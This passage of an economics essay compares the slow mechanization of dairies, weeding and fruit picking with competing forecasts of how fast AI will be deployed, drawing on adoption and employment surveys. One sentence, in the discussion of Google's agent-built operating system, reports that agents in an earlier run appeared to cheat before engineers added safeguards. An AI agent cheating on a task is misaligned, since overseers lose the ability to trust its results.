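*Can Technology Compensate for a Labor Shortage?* (Charlton and Kostandini, 2021) compares dairies in places with and without 287(g) agreements, which are named after a section of immigration law. Under these agreements, the federal government authorizes local officers to do some of the work of immigration agents. The comparison was possible because counties joined at different times and many never joined.

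They found that the agreements reduced production and labor spending per farm. Labor efficiency rose, and dairies became more likely to use some labor-saving technologies. The main operator also became more likely to have income from outside the farm.

These results partly support the labor-cost explanation. Farmers turned to machines when workers became scarce, but the average dairy still produced less than it otherwise would have. Operators with outside income may have been cutting back on farming. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain because local officials chose whether to sign. If they tended to sign where towns were spreading onto farmland, for example, dairies there might have declined anyway.

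Labor shortages on dairy farms can last for years. Michigan State University's *Dairy farm labor shortages, adaptation strategies and preferences for workforce policy options* puts the shortage in Michigan at between 16 and 19 percent from 2020 to 2024, compared with about 10 to 12 percent across the Great Lakes states. Robots milk the cows on Dale Hemminger's farm in upstate New York, but immigrants still milk most American dairy cows, according to WNYC's *Why Fewer Immigrants Doesn't Mean More Jobs*. One robot handles only about 60 cows, so a dairy with 3,000 cows would need about 50 robots. Large dairies can often milk more cheaply with a few workers in a big milking parlor.

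### Why milking and weeding came first

A milking robot can work every day of the year, while an apple-picking robot can work only during the harvest. If each machine costs $200,000, lasts ten years and can run 20 hours a day, with interest at 5 percent, its fixed cost is $25,000 a year. That comes to $3.42 an hour over 365 days of milking, but $20.83 an hour over a 60-day apple harvest. The harvest figure is about the same as a local worker's hourly wage, and it excludes the cost of power and dropped fruit.

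Weeding is also a forgiving job for a robot, because the machine doesn't have to handle the crop and a worker can hoe any weeds it misses. The Seattle company Carbon Robotics has sold the LaserWeeder since 2022. A tractor pulls the machine along the rows, and it uses cameras to distinguish weeds from vegetables and lasers to burn the weeds. According to the company, the original model covered up to two acres and killed about 200,000 weeds an hour.

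The LaserWeeder has sold for more than $1 million, so it suits large farms. If it costs $1.2 million and lasts eight years, the fixed cost at 5 percent interest is $180,000 a year. If it also saves ten hours of hand weeding per acre, worth $269 at the cost of a guest worker in California, and costs $69 per acre to run, it breaks even at 900 acres a year. A vegetable grower who plants two crops a year needs 450 acres of land to reach that, and the machine can weed the 900 acres in 450 hours.

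However, working machines don't guarantee a profitable business. FarmWise, a California company that also made weeding robots, could not continue on its own, and the vegetable company Taylor Farms bought its assets in 2025.

### Picking apples and strawberries

Picking has been much harder for robots, because they have to find ripe fruit among leaves and remove it without bruising it. Tougher varieties help less with fresh fruit than they did with canning tomatoes.

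In *Design, Integration, and Field Evaluation of a Robotic Apple Harvester*, Silwal, Davidson and colleagues (2017) tested a robotic apple picker in a commercial Washington orchard. The robot picked 127 of the 150 apples it attempted. It took an average of 1.5 seconds to locate each apple and 6 seconds to pick it, which is a rate of 480 apples an hour. If a hand picker takes two seconds an apple, a person is nearly four times as fast as the robot.

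The fruit a harvest robot misses matters as much as its speed. If an acre of apples is worth $12,000, leaving 15 percent on the trees costs the grower $1,800. The grower could hire a crew to pick the rest, but would still have to recruit and house them. Cotton planters had a similar problem when they could plow by tractor but still needed people for the harvest.

The strawberry robot in *An Autonomous Strawberry-Harvesting Robot* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2020) had more varied results. It worked in plastic tunnels and used its gripper to push leaves and unripe fruit aside. On the first attempt it picked between 50 and 97.1 percent of the strawberries, depending on how they grew, but it could not pick any that were completely surrounded by other fruit or leaves. Each pick took 6.1 seconds with one arm and 4.6 seconds with two, so the second arm raised output by only about a third.

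Both were research machines with no sale price. Abundant Robotics, a California company, got closer to the market with an apple picker that sucked fruit off the tree through a tube. The company began a commercial harvest in New Zealand in 2019 but closed in 2021 after failing to win enough business. These trials are several years old and robots have improved since, but growers still pick mostly by hand. Charlton (2026) reports in *Immigration Reform and Implications for the US Fruit Industry*, a review of recent research, that rising farm wages have increased efforts to mechanize but that people still do many tasks by hand. Charlton warns that stricter immigration policy could drastically reduce American fruit production.

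### Rebuilding the orchard

Apple growers have been redesigning their orchards in ways that help robots. They plant small trees close together and train the branches along wires, so the fruit hangs in a thin, flat wall instead of a deep, round canopy. The Washington trial took place in an orchard like this. T&G Global, Abundant's customer in New Zealand, had spent several years preparing its orchards for robots.

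This kind of crop redesign takes longer than switching to a new tomato, which growers replant every spring. If growers replace apple trees every 20 years, they replant only 5 percent of orchards each year. Even if every replanting used the new layout, going from none to half of orchards would take ten years. Growers with healthy old trees are in a similar position to farmers who kept their horses in the 1920s.

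Flat orchards also make hand picking faster, because workers can reach the fruit without ladders, so a robot can save fewer hours of labor. Even if a robot picks far more fruit in a new orchard than in an old one, it might save the grower less money than that improvement suggests.

### Buying the fruit abroad

A grower who can't afford hand labor can stop growing the crop instead of buying a robot. The break-even formula leaves out this option because it only compares the costs of a machine and hand labor.

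Suppose an acre of fruit earns $2,500 after every cost except picking, and another crop on the same land would earn a profit of $300. At $26.90 an hour, hand picking costs $2,690 an acre, so the grower loses money. The hypothetical robot costs less than hand picking on any farm larger than 87 acres, but just above that size the saving is small and the fruit still loses money. With the robot, fruit earns more than the other crop only on farms larger than 300 acres. Growers with between 87 and 300 acres would therefore earn more from the other crop, even though a robot could pick their fruit for less than people could.

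Imports make this more likely by holding down fruit prices. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that officials expected a record agricultural trade deficit of $49.5 billion in 2025, partly because Americans were importing more of the labor-intensive crops that cost less to grow abroad. Labor accounts for nearly 15 percent of farms' cash spending overall but more than 40 percent in specialties such as nurseries and greenhouses, so rising wages threaten those growers much more than they threaten wheat farmers.

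The department also thought imports could not replace lost American crops in the near term. That seems reasonable for a single season, since foreign growers need time to plant more. Over several years, though, some American growers could close and production could move abroad, much as it seems to have left the states that lost their braceros after 1964.

### Evidence to look for

If labor costs set the pace of mechanization, growers should buy fewer machines where the October 2025 rule cut those costs most. Sweet potatoes would be a useful test because farmers grow them in California, where the minimum wage for guest workers fell by 15 percent, and in Mississippi and Louisiana, where it fell by more than 40 percent. If the new formula restores higher pay, the difference in machine purchases should shrink. Dairies offer a separate test because the federal government signed hundreds of new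 287(g) agreements in 2025. Dairies in places covered by those agreements should install milking robots faster than similar dairies elsewhere.

If picking robots have been slow to spread mainly because they do not yet work well enough, growers should adopt them soon after they do well in ordinary orchards, even where guest workers have become cheaper. To test this, researchers would need to report how much of the ripe fruit the robots pick, how much they bruise it and how fast they work, in orchards not specially prepared for them. If a robot matched a hand crew on all three measures and large growers still hired guest workers, its performance could no longer explain the delay, and its price compared with labor would be a more likely reason.

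Which farms use harvest robots should show how much farm size and credit matter. Labor contractors, who held 43 percent of certified H-2A jobs in fiscal 2024, already move crews from farm to farm and could do the same with robots. If small farms hire robots from contractors as often as large farms buy them, farm size is not much of a barrier, but it probably is one if only large farms with cheap credit use them.

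Researchers will have worse wage data for these tests than they would have had a few years ago. The Farm Labor Survey has ended, and its replacement began to include farms only in 2026, with the first results due in May 2027 at the earliest. Pay may appear to jump or fall between the two surveys because they cover different employers. Comparing states within the new survey will therefore be more reliable than comparing pay before and after the rule.

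## Three views of how fast capable AI will be deployed

Employers still pay people to do much of the office work that AI systems can do at least partly, and writers on AI disagree about why. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks the systems lack an ability that most jobs need. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that organizations, professions and laws change slowly, however good the systems become. Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues compared the price of AI systems with the wages they could save, and found that most were not worth buying. All of them argue mainly from offices, factories and hospitals, so any match between their views and the explanations of slow farm mechanization is an inference.

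### Systems that can't learn a job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse that hides how little AI models can yet do outside programming. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist talked about checking slides to see whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel doesn't dispute that, but points out that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a biologist does many small tasks like this, which change from day to day. Building a training program for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a new human assistant would learn them from explanations and practice.

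As further evidence, Patel notes that AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, and Patel reasons that companies would not bother with this training if they expected their models to learn on the job soon. The inference is weak for common tools because, as Patel concedes, it is cheaper to teach a model to use a browser once than to have it learn again at every company.

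Patel explains why capable AI would spread fast by quoting the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately. AI with the same abilities could do so too. Patel thinks companies would find AI even easier to hire than a person, because it could read all their messages and files in minutes. Once one copy had worked well, a company could start as many more as it needed, whereas employers can't easily tell good human applicants from bad ones.

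*Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of chips, software and remotely operated robots that can found companies, do research and pick up new skills without help, as ambitious adults do. Byrnes says that no such system exists and that a language model asked to run a company for years would fail. The post criticizes economists who treat AGI as one more machine that people will have to adapt to each new use. Byrnes expects that people won't need to do this, because AGI could work out an unfamiliar job for itself.

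Patel uses the immigrant argument, which is about future AI, to conclude that today's systems are not as capable as people. If they were, they would have spread almost at once, which they have not done.

Patel defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge work jobs, and expects it within a decade or two. Human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. Patel forecasts that by 2030 AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year but will not have automated all knowledge work. Byrnes has guessed that AGI will take 5 to 25 years, but allows that it could arrive earlier or later than that.

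This resembles the argument that farm machines were not ready. A corn farmer who bought a Fordson tractor still had to feed most of the horses, and an employer whose AI system handles part of a job still has to pay the person who does the rest. The bracero program also illustrates Byrnes's distinction between a worker and a machine. A newly arrived bracero could pick tomatoes without the new tomato variety and cannery changes that the harvester required.

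But immigrants start work quickly only where the law allows it. Braceros could come only while the US government let them, and even experienced doctors who move to the United States usually have to pass exams and repeat part of their training before they can practice. Licensing rules written for people could delay an AI doctor even longer.

Patel also judges capability partly by sales, which is a more serious weakness. He says that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3, Google's leading model in late 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. Because AI companies don't earn trillions of dollars, he concludes that his earlier idea of AGI was too narrow. He may be right, but if AI counts as capable only once employers spend trillions on it, then by definition capable AI can't be adopted slowly. The same problem would arise if a farm machine counted as ready only when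 it sold well.

Researchers can test Patel's claim about learning on the job without looking at sales. They could have a system work in an unfamiliar office for a month and see whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

### Organizations that can't change quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. Their forecast depends on separating steps that other forecasters often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use one.

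Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also divides the spread of a product into an early adoption stage, when people learn to use it, and an adaptation stage, when organizations and laws change to suit it. The table gives an example of each stage from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, and adds a parallel from the history of cotton picking.

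| Stage | AI example | Cotton parallel (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Moistened spindles, 1928 |
| Products | An AI code editor | Commercial picker, 1948 |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Western growers buying pickers around 1951 |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | New field layouts, chemical leaf removal, new equipment in gins |

Each stage can only go so fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI does little to speed up the last one. People's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while changes that many organizations have to make together are much less predictable. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to modernize it does enormous and increasingly obvious harm. Narayanan also cites the electrification of factories, which Paul David, the economic historian of the reaper,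 made well known. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. Their use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies now have to work on products and adoption as well as models. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to help the farm-equipment company John Deere and individual farmers use AI for advice on applying pesticide. But the GPT-5 episode is also slight evidence against their view, because a habit that seemed slow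 to change did so as soon as OpenAI redesigned its product.

### Why safety-critical work lags

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill people. According to Prospect, they studied hospital trials of systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found that the systems often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer to develop than engineers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

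Rare errors take a long time to rule out. Suppose a hospital will accept no more than one serious error in 10,000 cases. Even if the system makes no errors during testing, the hospital needs about 30,000 cases to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is that low, because a system with exactly that error rate would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through them all:

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

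A hospital with 3,000 suitable cases a year would need ten years to supply 30,000, although ten similar hospitals could supply them in one. A more intelligent system needs just as many cases, though old records or realistic simulations might supply some of them.

Doctors also face malpractice suits and professional discipline if they rely on a bad tool, and regulators must approve many medical devices. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but often for routine tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

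Passing the safety tests may not be enough for AI to be deployed. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers but notes that people still resist them. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that restrictions on who may practice law could keep consumers from using AI for legal help. Where lawyers can use AI, both sides in a dispute may do more work, with little benefit to either client.

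### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view

The biggest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their original essay. In the 2025 guide, they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. But they accepted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

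By July 2026 the thesis included the exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, Narayanan expects that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organization whose first agenda item is measuring progress toward AI self-improvement. In early tests, they had AI agents do open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's group sees a growing gap between this kind of work and tasks with easily checked results, on which AI has improved rapidly. This is close to Patel's complaint, so even people who emphasize how slowly organizations adopt AI now give some weight to what AI still can't do.

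Kapoor and colleagues also put more emphasis on removing obstacles. They accept that clinical trials may delay a drug for years even if AI discovers it quickly, but they also consider how to shorten the delay. Computer simulations might replace part of a trial, and governments could reform the agencies that oversee it.

This view is closest to the explanation of farm mechanization based on farm size, credit and tenancy. Yearly tenancy contracts gave Southern planters little reason to buy a tractor, and a better tractor would not have changed those contracts.

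Critics have found the view hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call its core almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025 but decline to describe 2035 or 2045. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that they may be predicting something close to AGI within a few decades, in which case "normal" would describe the pace of AI's arrival better than the size of its effects. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines took over that too.

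Slow organizations also delay deployment less if faster ones can replace them. Many of California's small tomato growers never adapted to the harvester, because larger growers took their place. A company that built its work around AI from the start would have no old routines to change, and it could take customers from established companies. Licensing would restrain such newcomers in medicine and law, but probably much less in advertising or design.

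### Costs and wages, task by task

Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues published *Beyond AI Exposure* in 2024, when many studies counted a task as exposed to AI if a system could do it at any cost. They examined computer vision, software that analyzes images. For each visual task, they asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be. They then compared the estimated cost of building and running such a system with the wages employers paid for the time spent on the task.

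One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks could save the bakery at most $14,400 a year, far less than its own system would cost.

Only 23 percent of the wages that employers paid for visual tasks went to tasks worth automating at the prices of the time. A vendor that served many bakeries could spread the cost, as reaper owners did when they cut their neighbors' grain. The forecast was for gradual change. If costs fell by half every year, machines would be cheaper than people for half of the visual tasks by 2026, but people would still be cheaper for some in 2042.

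These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The vision systems in the study needed data and engineering for each task, whereas one general-purpose model can inspect a photograph, read a form and draft a letter, and its developer spreads the training cost over millions of users. Each employer still has to connect the model to its records, test it and pay someone to check its work. These costs vary much more between workplaces than the price of the model does.

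The method is essentially Paul David's comparison for the reaper, so it matches the labor-cost explanation of farm mechanization. The main difference is that AI systems mostly become worth buying because their costs fall, whereas farm machines often did because wages rose.

Patel's example of a biologist illustrates how learning on the job would affect those costs. Suppose the biologist costs $60 an hour and takes three minutes to examine a slide, so each slide costs $3. With an AI system, the laboratory would pay 50 cents a slide to run the model and 50 cents for the biologist to spend half a minute checking the result, saving $2 a slide before fixed costs.

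| System | Yearly fixed cost | Gain per slide | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom-built for the laboratory | $20,000 | $2.00 | 10,000 slides a year |
| Custom-built, with free computing | $20,000 | $2.50 | 8,000 slides a year |
| Learns from the biologist's instructions | $1,000 | $2.00 | 500 slides a year |

Free computing would lower the break-even size by a fifth, but a system that the biologist could teach would lower it by 95 percent. The capability that Patel says is missing is therefore partly a matter of cost. A developer could already build a system for this task, but it would cost too much for a laboratory with a few thousand slides.

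Many published tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, don't report their costs. Google did in May 2026, when it announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The agents used 2.6 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, averaging about 35 cents per million. A critique in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, credits Google for giving the figure but points out how much it leaves out. The instructions ran to thousands of lines, and Google did not say how many attempts they took. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, so engineers added safeguards and started again.

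In the break-even formula, the $916.92 is a running cost, and nobody outside Google knows the fixed cost. The wages saved are also unclear, because few employers would pay someone to write a simple operating system. Students often write them as course projects, and public versions are easy to find.

Cost comparisons like Svanberg and Thompson's also assume that employers buy a system once it saves them money. They may give a reasonable estimate for the whole economy but fail to predict which hospitals or law firms will adopt late, just as Manuelli and Seshadri's tractor model could not explain why the South lagged in adopting tractors.

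### Where the views part

The forecasts for the next few years differ less than the rhetoric suggests. Patel doesn't expect AI to have automated all knowledge work by 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. Their predictions would differ greatly if an AI system could learn any office job from experience.

| View | Closest farm explanation (inferred) | What would happen next |
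|---|---|---|
| Patel and Byrnes | Machines and crops were not ready | Employers would take on AI faster than they hire people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Farm size, credit and tenancy held machines back | Employers would still have to wait for changes in working methods, professions and laws |
| Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues | Labor was cheap | AI would spread to smaller employers and less common tasks as fixed costs fell |

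Patel and Byrnes think sufficiently capable AI would fit itself into a company. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the company is often not free to let it do so. Both could be right about different jobs. A bookkeeper who works remotely already receives files and returns accounts, so a client could switch to an AI bookkeeper and change almost nothing else. A hospital can't hand over diagnosis in the same way, because the law holds doctors responsible for it.

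A shortage of computing power could also slow the deployment of AI, even if every employer wanted it. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader argued that shortages of chips and electricity would limit even very powerful AI. Byrnes replied that people or AI systems would design around any shortage, and that human brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. Brains show that intelligence requires no rare materials, but people might still be unable to build enough artificial brains within a few years. While chips were scarce, their owners would rent them to whoever paid most, so AI would probably replace highly paid workers long before low-paid ones.

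Forecasts also differ on whether AI must be widely used before it can improve much further. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, traces their slow forecast partly to the assumption that developers need experience from real workplaces to improve AI, so each generation must wait for employers to deploy the one before it. It also describes the opposite possibility, that an AI system trained to be an exceptional programmer might develop general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback.

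AI could keep improving for years while hospitals and law firms changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between what AI can do and what employers use it for to widen, while Patel and Byrnes would expect it to close quickly once AI systems could learn as people do.

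## How far the farm record carries over to AI

Some of the delays in farm mechanization had little to do with the price or delivery of a machine, and employers who use AI still face several of them. AI may therefore not spread much faster than farm machines did, even though it is easier to start using. An employer can rent an AI system and start using it the same day, whereas a cotton planter who wanted a mechanical picker had to buy an expensive machine and change the way the crop grew.

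### Which delays AI removes

| Feature of AI | Closest farm experience | Likely effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Employers pay by use | Hired reapers and custom plowing | Shorter, because small employers can start without buying anything |
| It runs on distant computers | Farmers kept healthy horses until they wore out | Shorter, because there is little old equipment to replace |
| It improves within months | Tractor quality more than doubled in 35 years | Unclear, because better systems suit more jobs but buyers may wait for them |
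| Developers can copy it | Factories had to build every harvester | Shorter, unless computing power runs out |
| Employers must fit it into their work | New tomato varieties and cannery equipment | Longer |
| People must check its work | Workers sorted tomatoes on the harvester | Longer |
| Someone is liable for its mistakes | No close parallel | Longer, especially in medicine, law and transport |

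Paying per use helps more with AI than it did with reapers. Neighboring farmers all needed a reaper in the same few weeks, but offices work all year, and the same computers can serve customers in Europe and California at different times of day.

Even AI that needs little equipment on site can be delayed by a firm's earlier purchases. A programmer can install GitHub Copilot, an AI system that helps write code, in minutes. Yet *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found that the timing of its adoption at 5,414 multinational firms depended partly on when each firm was due to review its software purchases. Farmers similarly waited for their horses to age, though software reviews usually come around sooner.

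Rapid improvement can also delay a purchase. Suppose the laboratory that saves $2 a slide with a custom-built AI system could set it up for $20,000 now or $10,000 next year. A laboratory with 4,000 slides a year would lose $8,000 in savings by waiting but pay $10,000 less for the system, so it should wait. One with 6,000 slides would lose $12,000, so it should buy now. Tractor buyers faced the same choice, but tractors improved so slowly that it made little difference to when they bought.

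Checking limits how much labor even a perfect machine can save. If a task takes an hour and an AI system does it instantly, but a person needs 20 minutes to check the result, the employer saves 40 minutes at most. The tomato harvester needed so many sorters in 1965 that harvesting an acre with it still took more than half as much labor as picking by hand. Growers accepted this because picking took so long. An employer gains much less from AI if its staff can do a task almost as quickly as they can check it.

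### Waymo and the freeways

Regulators can also limit a system that already works well. Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways because several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

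Regulation is partly responsible for the delay, but the technology is also unfinished. A car that drives into a closed road is not quite ready for freeways, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had no fix yet for one of the two recalls. Still, this is a stricter standard than states apply to human drivers, who are not all barred from freeways when a few ignore a closure.

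The difference arises partly because many copies of an AI system run the same software. Waymo's cars presumably share most of theirs, so a fault in a few cars could affect the whole fleet, and a regulator has good reason to stop them all. Similarly, a hospital that uses the same AI system as a thousand others can adopt it quickly but could also lose it overnight, so it may keep paying staff who can take over. Farmers had to plan for their own harvesters breaking down, but not for every harvester in the state stopping on the same day.

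### A harvester or a guest worker

Braceros could pick the crops growers already had, while the tomato harvester depended on changes to the plant and the canneries. If current AI is like a guest worker, as Byrnes expects future AI to be, employers can use it without changing much else, but if it is like the harvester, they have yet to make most of the changes it depends on.

There is good evidence that AI can fit into existing work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. They found that workers sometimes used AI at businesses that had not formally adopted it. Farmworkers could hardly have used a tomato harvester that way. AI agents can also take on longer tasks than before. METR, which tests AI systems, found that by April 2026 the best systems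 had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take people three hours.

Other evidence supports the comparison with the harvester. Among businesses that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales and marketing. They were least likely to use it in production, distribution and sourcing, where the work depends on physical goods and on other companies. Even in programming, where agents are strongest, Google's team of agents needed thousands of lines of instructions to build an operating system. Programming was also unusually well prepared for AI, because the work is already on a computer and programmers routinely write automatic tests that an agent can run to check its code.

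In the same survey, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, businesses that used AI in more functions and invested more in their operations to support it were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. After accounting for these differences, workers' own use of AI for tasks like writing was not significantly linked to job cuts. This is only a correlation, and a business that already planned to cut staff might have invested more for that reason. But it suggests that AI acts as extra labor, like a guest worker, while employees are handing it tasks, and replaces employees, like a mechanical harvester, once an employer tries to do without them.

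If so, the two comparisons also interact. Growers put off buying harvesters while they could still hire braceros. Employers may likewise put off redesigning the work while their agents can fill in the old forms and click through the old software, even if the redesign would eventually save much more.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share that had rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Health care was above average, at 27.6 percent. Liability is a serious obstacle there, but a clinic can use AI for paperwork long before it trusts AI with a diagnosis.

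Large businesses use AI more, but the pattern differs from that for tractors. In Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the share of businesses using AI, averaged over six recent surveys, is 40.7 percent for those with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 percent for every size group under 50. Businesses with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine. That would be surprising if a business had to be large for AI to be worth its cost, and it fits the idea that paying by use has removed much of the advantage of being big.

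Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent of businesses said yes. When it began asking about AI used in any business function, the share immediately rose to about 18 percent, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. Since October 19, 2026, the bureau has called the technology "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and this change in wording may also shift the next figures.

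Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count different things. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three of them. At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of firms used AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to the trade publication TechInformed. A company with 10,000 employees counts once in the first figure and 10,000 times in the last, even if most of those employees never use AI.

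FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a still more misleading figure, that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. The number appears to come from Ramp, a business payments company, whose figure of 55.9 percent covers only the businesses in its own transaction data (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

Most people who use AI at work use it for a small part of the week. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates that 40.5 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, for 5.3 percent of all work hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they use it for about five hours in a 40-hour week, and it saves them about two hours. The figures have hardly grown in a year. The share of workers was 40.7 percent in November 2025. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist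 2026) reported higher figures for May, at 45.2 percent of workers and 6.3 percent of hours. Either use fell over the summer, or the survey's estimates vary by several points from one round to the next.

A small group of workers has seen their jobs change much more than these averages suggest. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 workers for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that 55 percent did not use AI regularly, while the 9 percent who saved at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. In information technology, 74 percent of workers saved an hour or more a week, compared with 26 percent in health care and social assistance. The survey recruited people online and not at random, and people are poor judges of the time they save, but such a large gap between industries is unlikely to be an accident. It resembles the gap between crops in the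 early 1930s, when many wheat farmers had tractors and most corn farmers were still waiting for one that suited them.

### Using AI is not the same as replacing workers

A business can adopt AI without employing fewer people. The table lists measures that come progressively closer to replacing labor.

| Measure (United States) | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
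| Businesses that use AI in any function | 24.6% | October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Work hours saved | 2.1% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Businesses where AI reduced employment in the last six months | 2.0% | Winter 2025–26 | Tabarrok |

Slightly more businesses, 2.3 percent, reported that AI had increased employment. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of businesses using AI did so only to help people with their tasks. Of those that had replaced some tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Results from other countries are similar. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity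 over the past three years. They expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three.

Households, like businesses, seem to use AI mostly for things they would not have hired someone to do. In June 2025, 57 percent of American adults reported that someone in their household had recently used AI, but only 4.5 percent had used it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026).

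Surveys about job cuts can miss people whom employers never hired. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost the same as a person, firms dismissed nobody but filled vacancies with AI, and unemployment rose by 9.2 points. Unemployment rose less with cheaper AI because the lower cost let firms expand. The size of these effects depends on the simulation's assumptions, particularly about how much more customers buy when prices fall, but slower hiring is plausible.

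Raymond and Dillon found this pattern in programming. A year after firms adopted Copilot because of a scheduled software review, their quarterly hiring of technical workers was 29 percent lower. The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that consisted mostly of coding. They found no effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff. If a firm normally hires 3 percent of its technical staff each quarter, a 29 percent cut in hiring amounts to less than 1 percent of the staff, so a change in the total would take a while to appear.

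Data from Ramp seem to point the other way. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that the firms that spent the most on AI increased their workforce by about 10 percent after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12 percent. But growing firms may buy more AI. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters were hiring more people before Copilot existed, and they used review dates to try to remove this problem, so their estimate is the better guide to AI's effect on hiring, at least for programmers.

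### Revenue and the forecasts that were too low

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than the hours people spend using AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers that sell mainly AI, had a combined annualized revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) of $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The mismatch may be because many customers are outside the United States, heavy users such as programmers spend far more than others, and agents that work unattended earn revenue without adding to anyone's hours.

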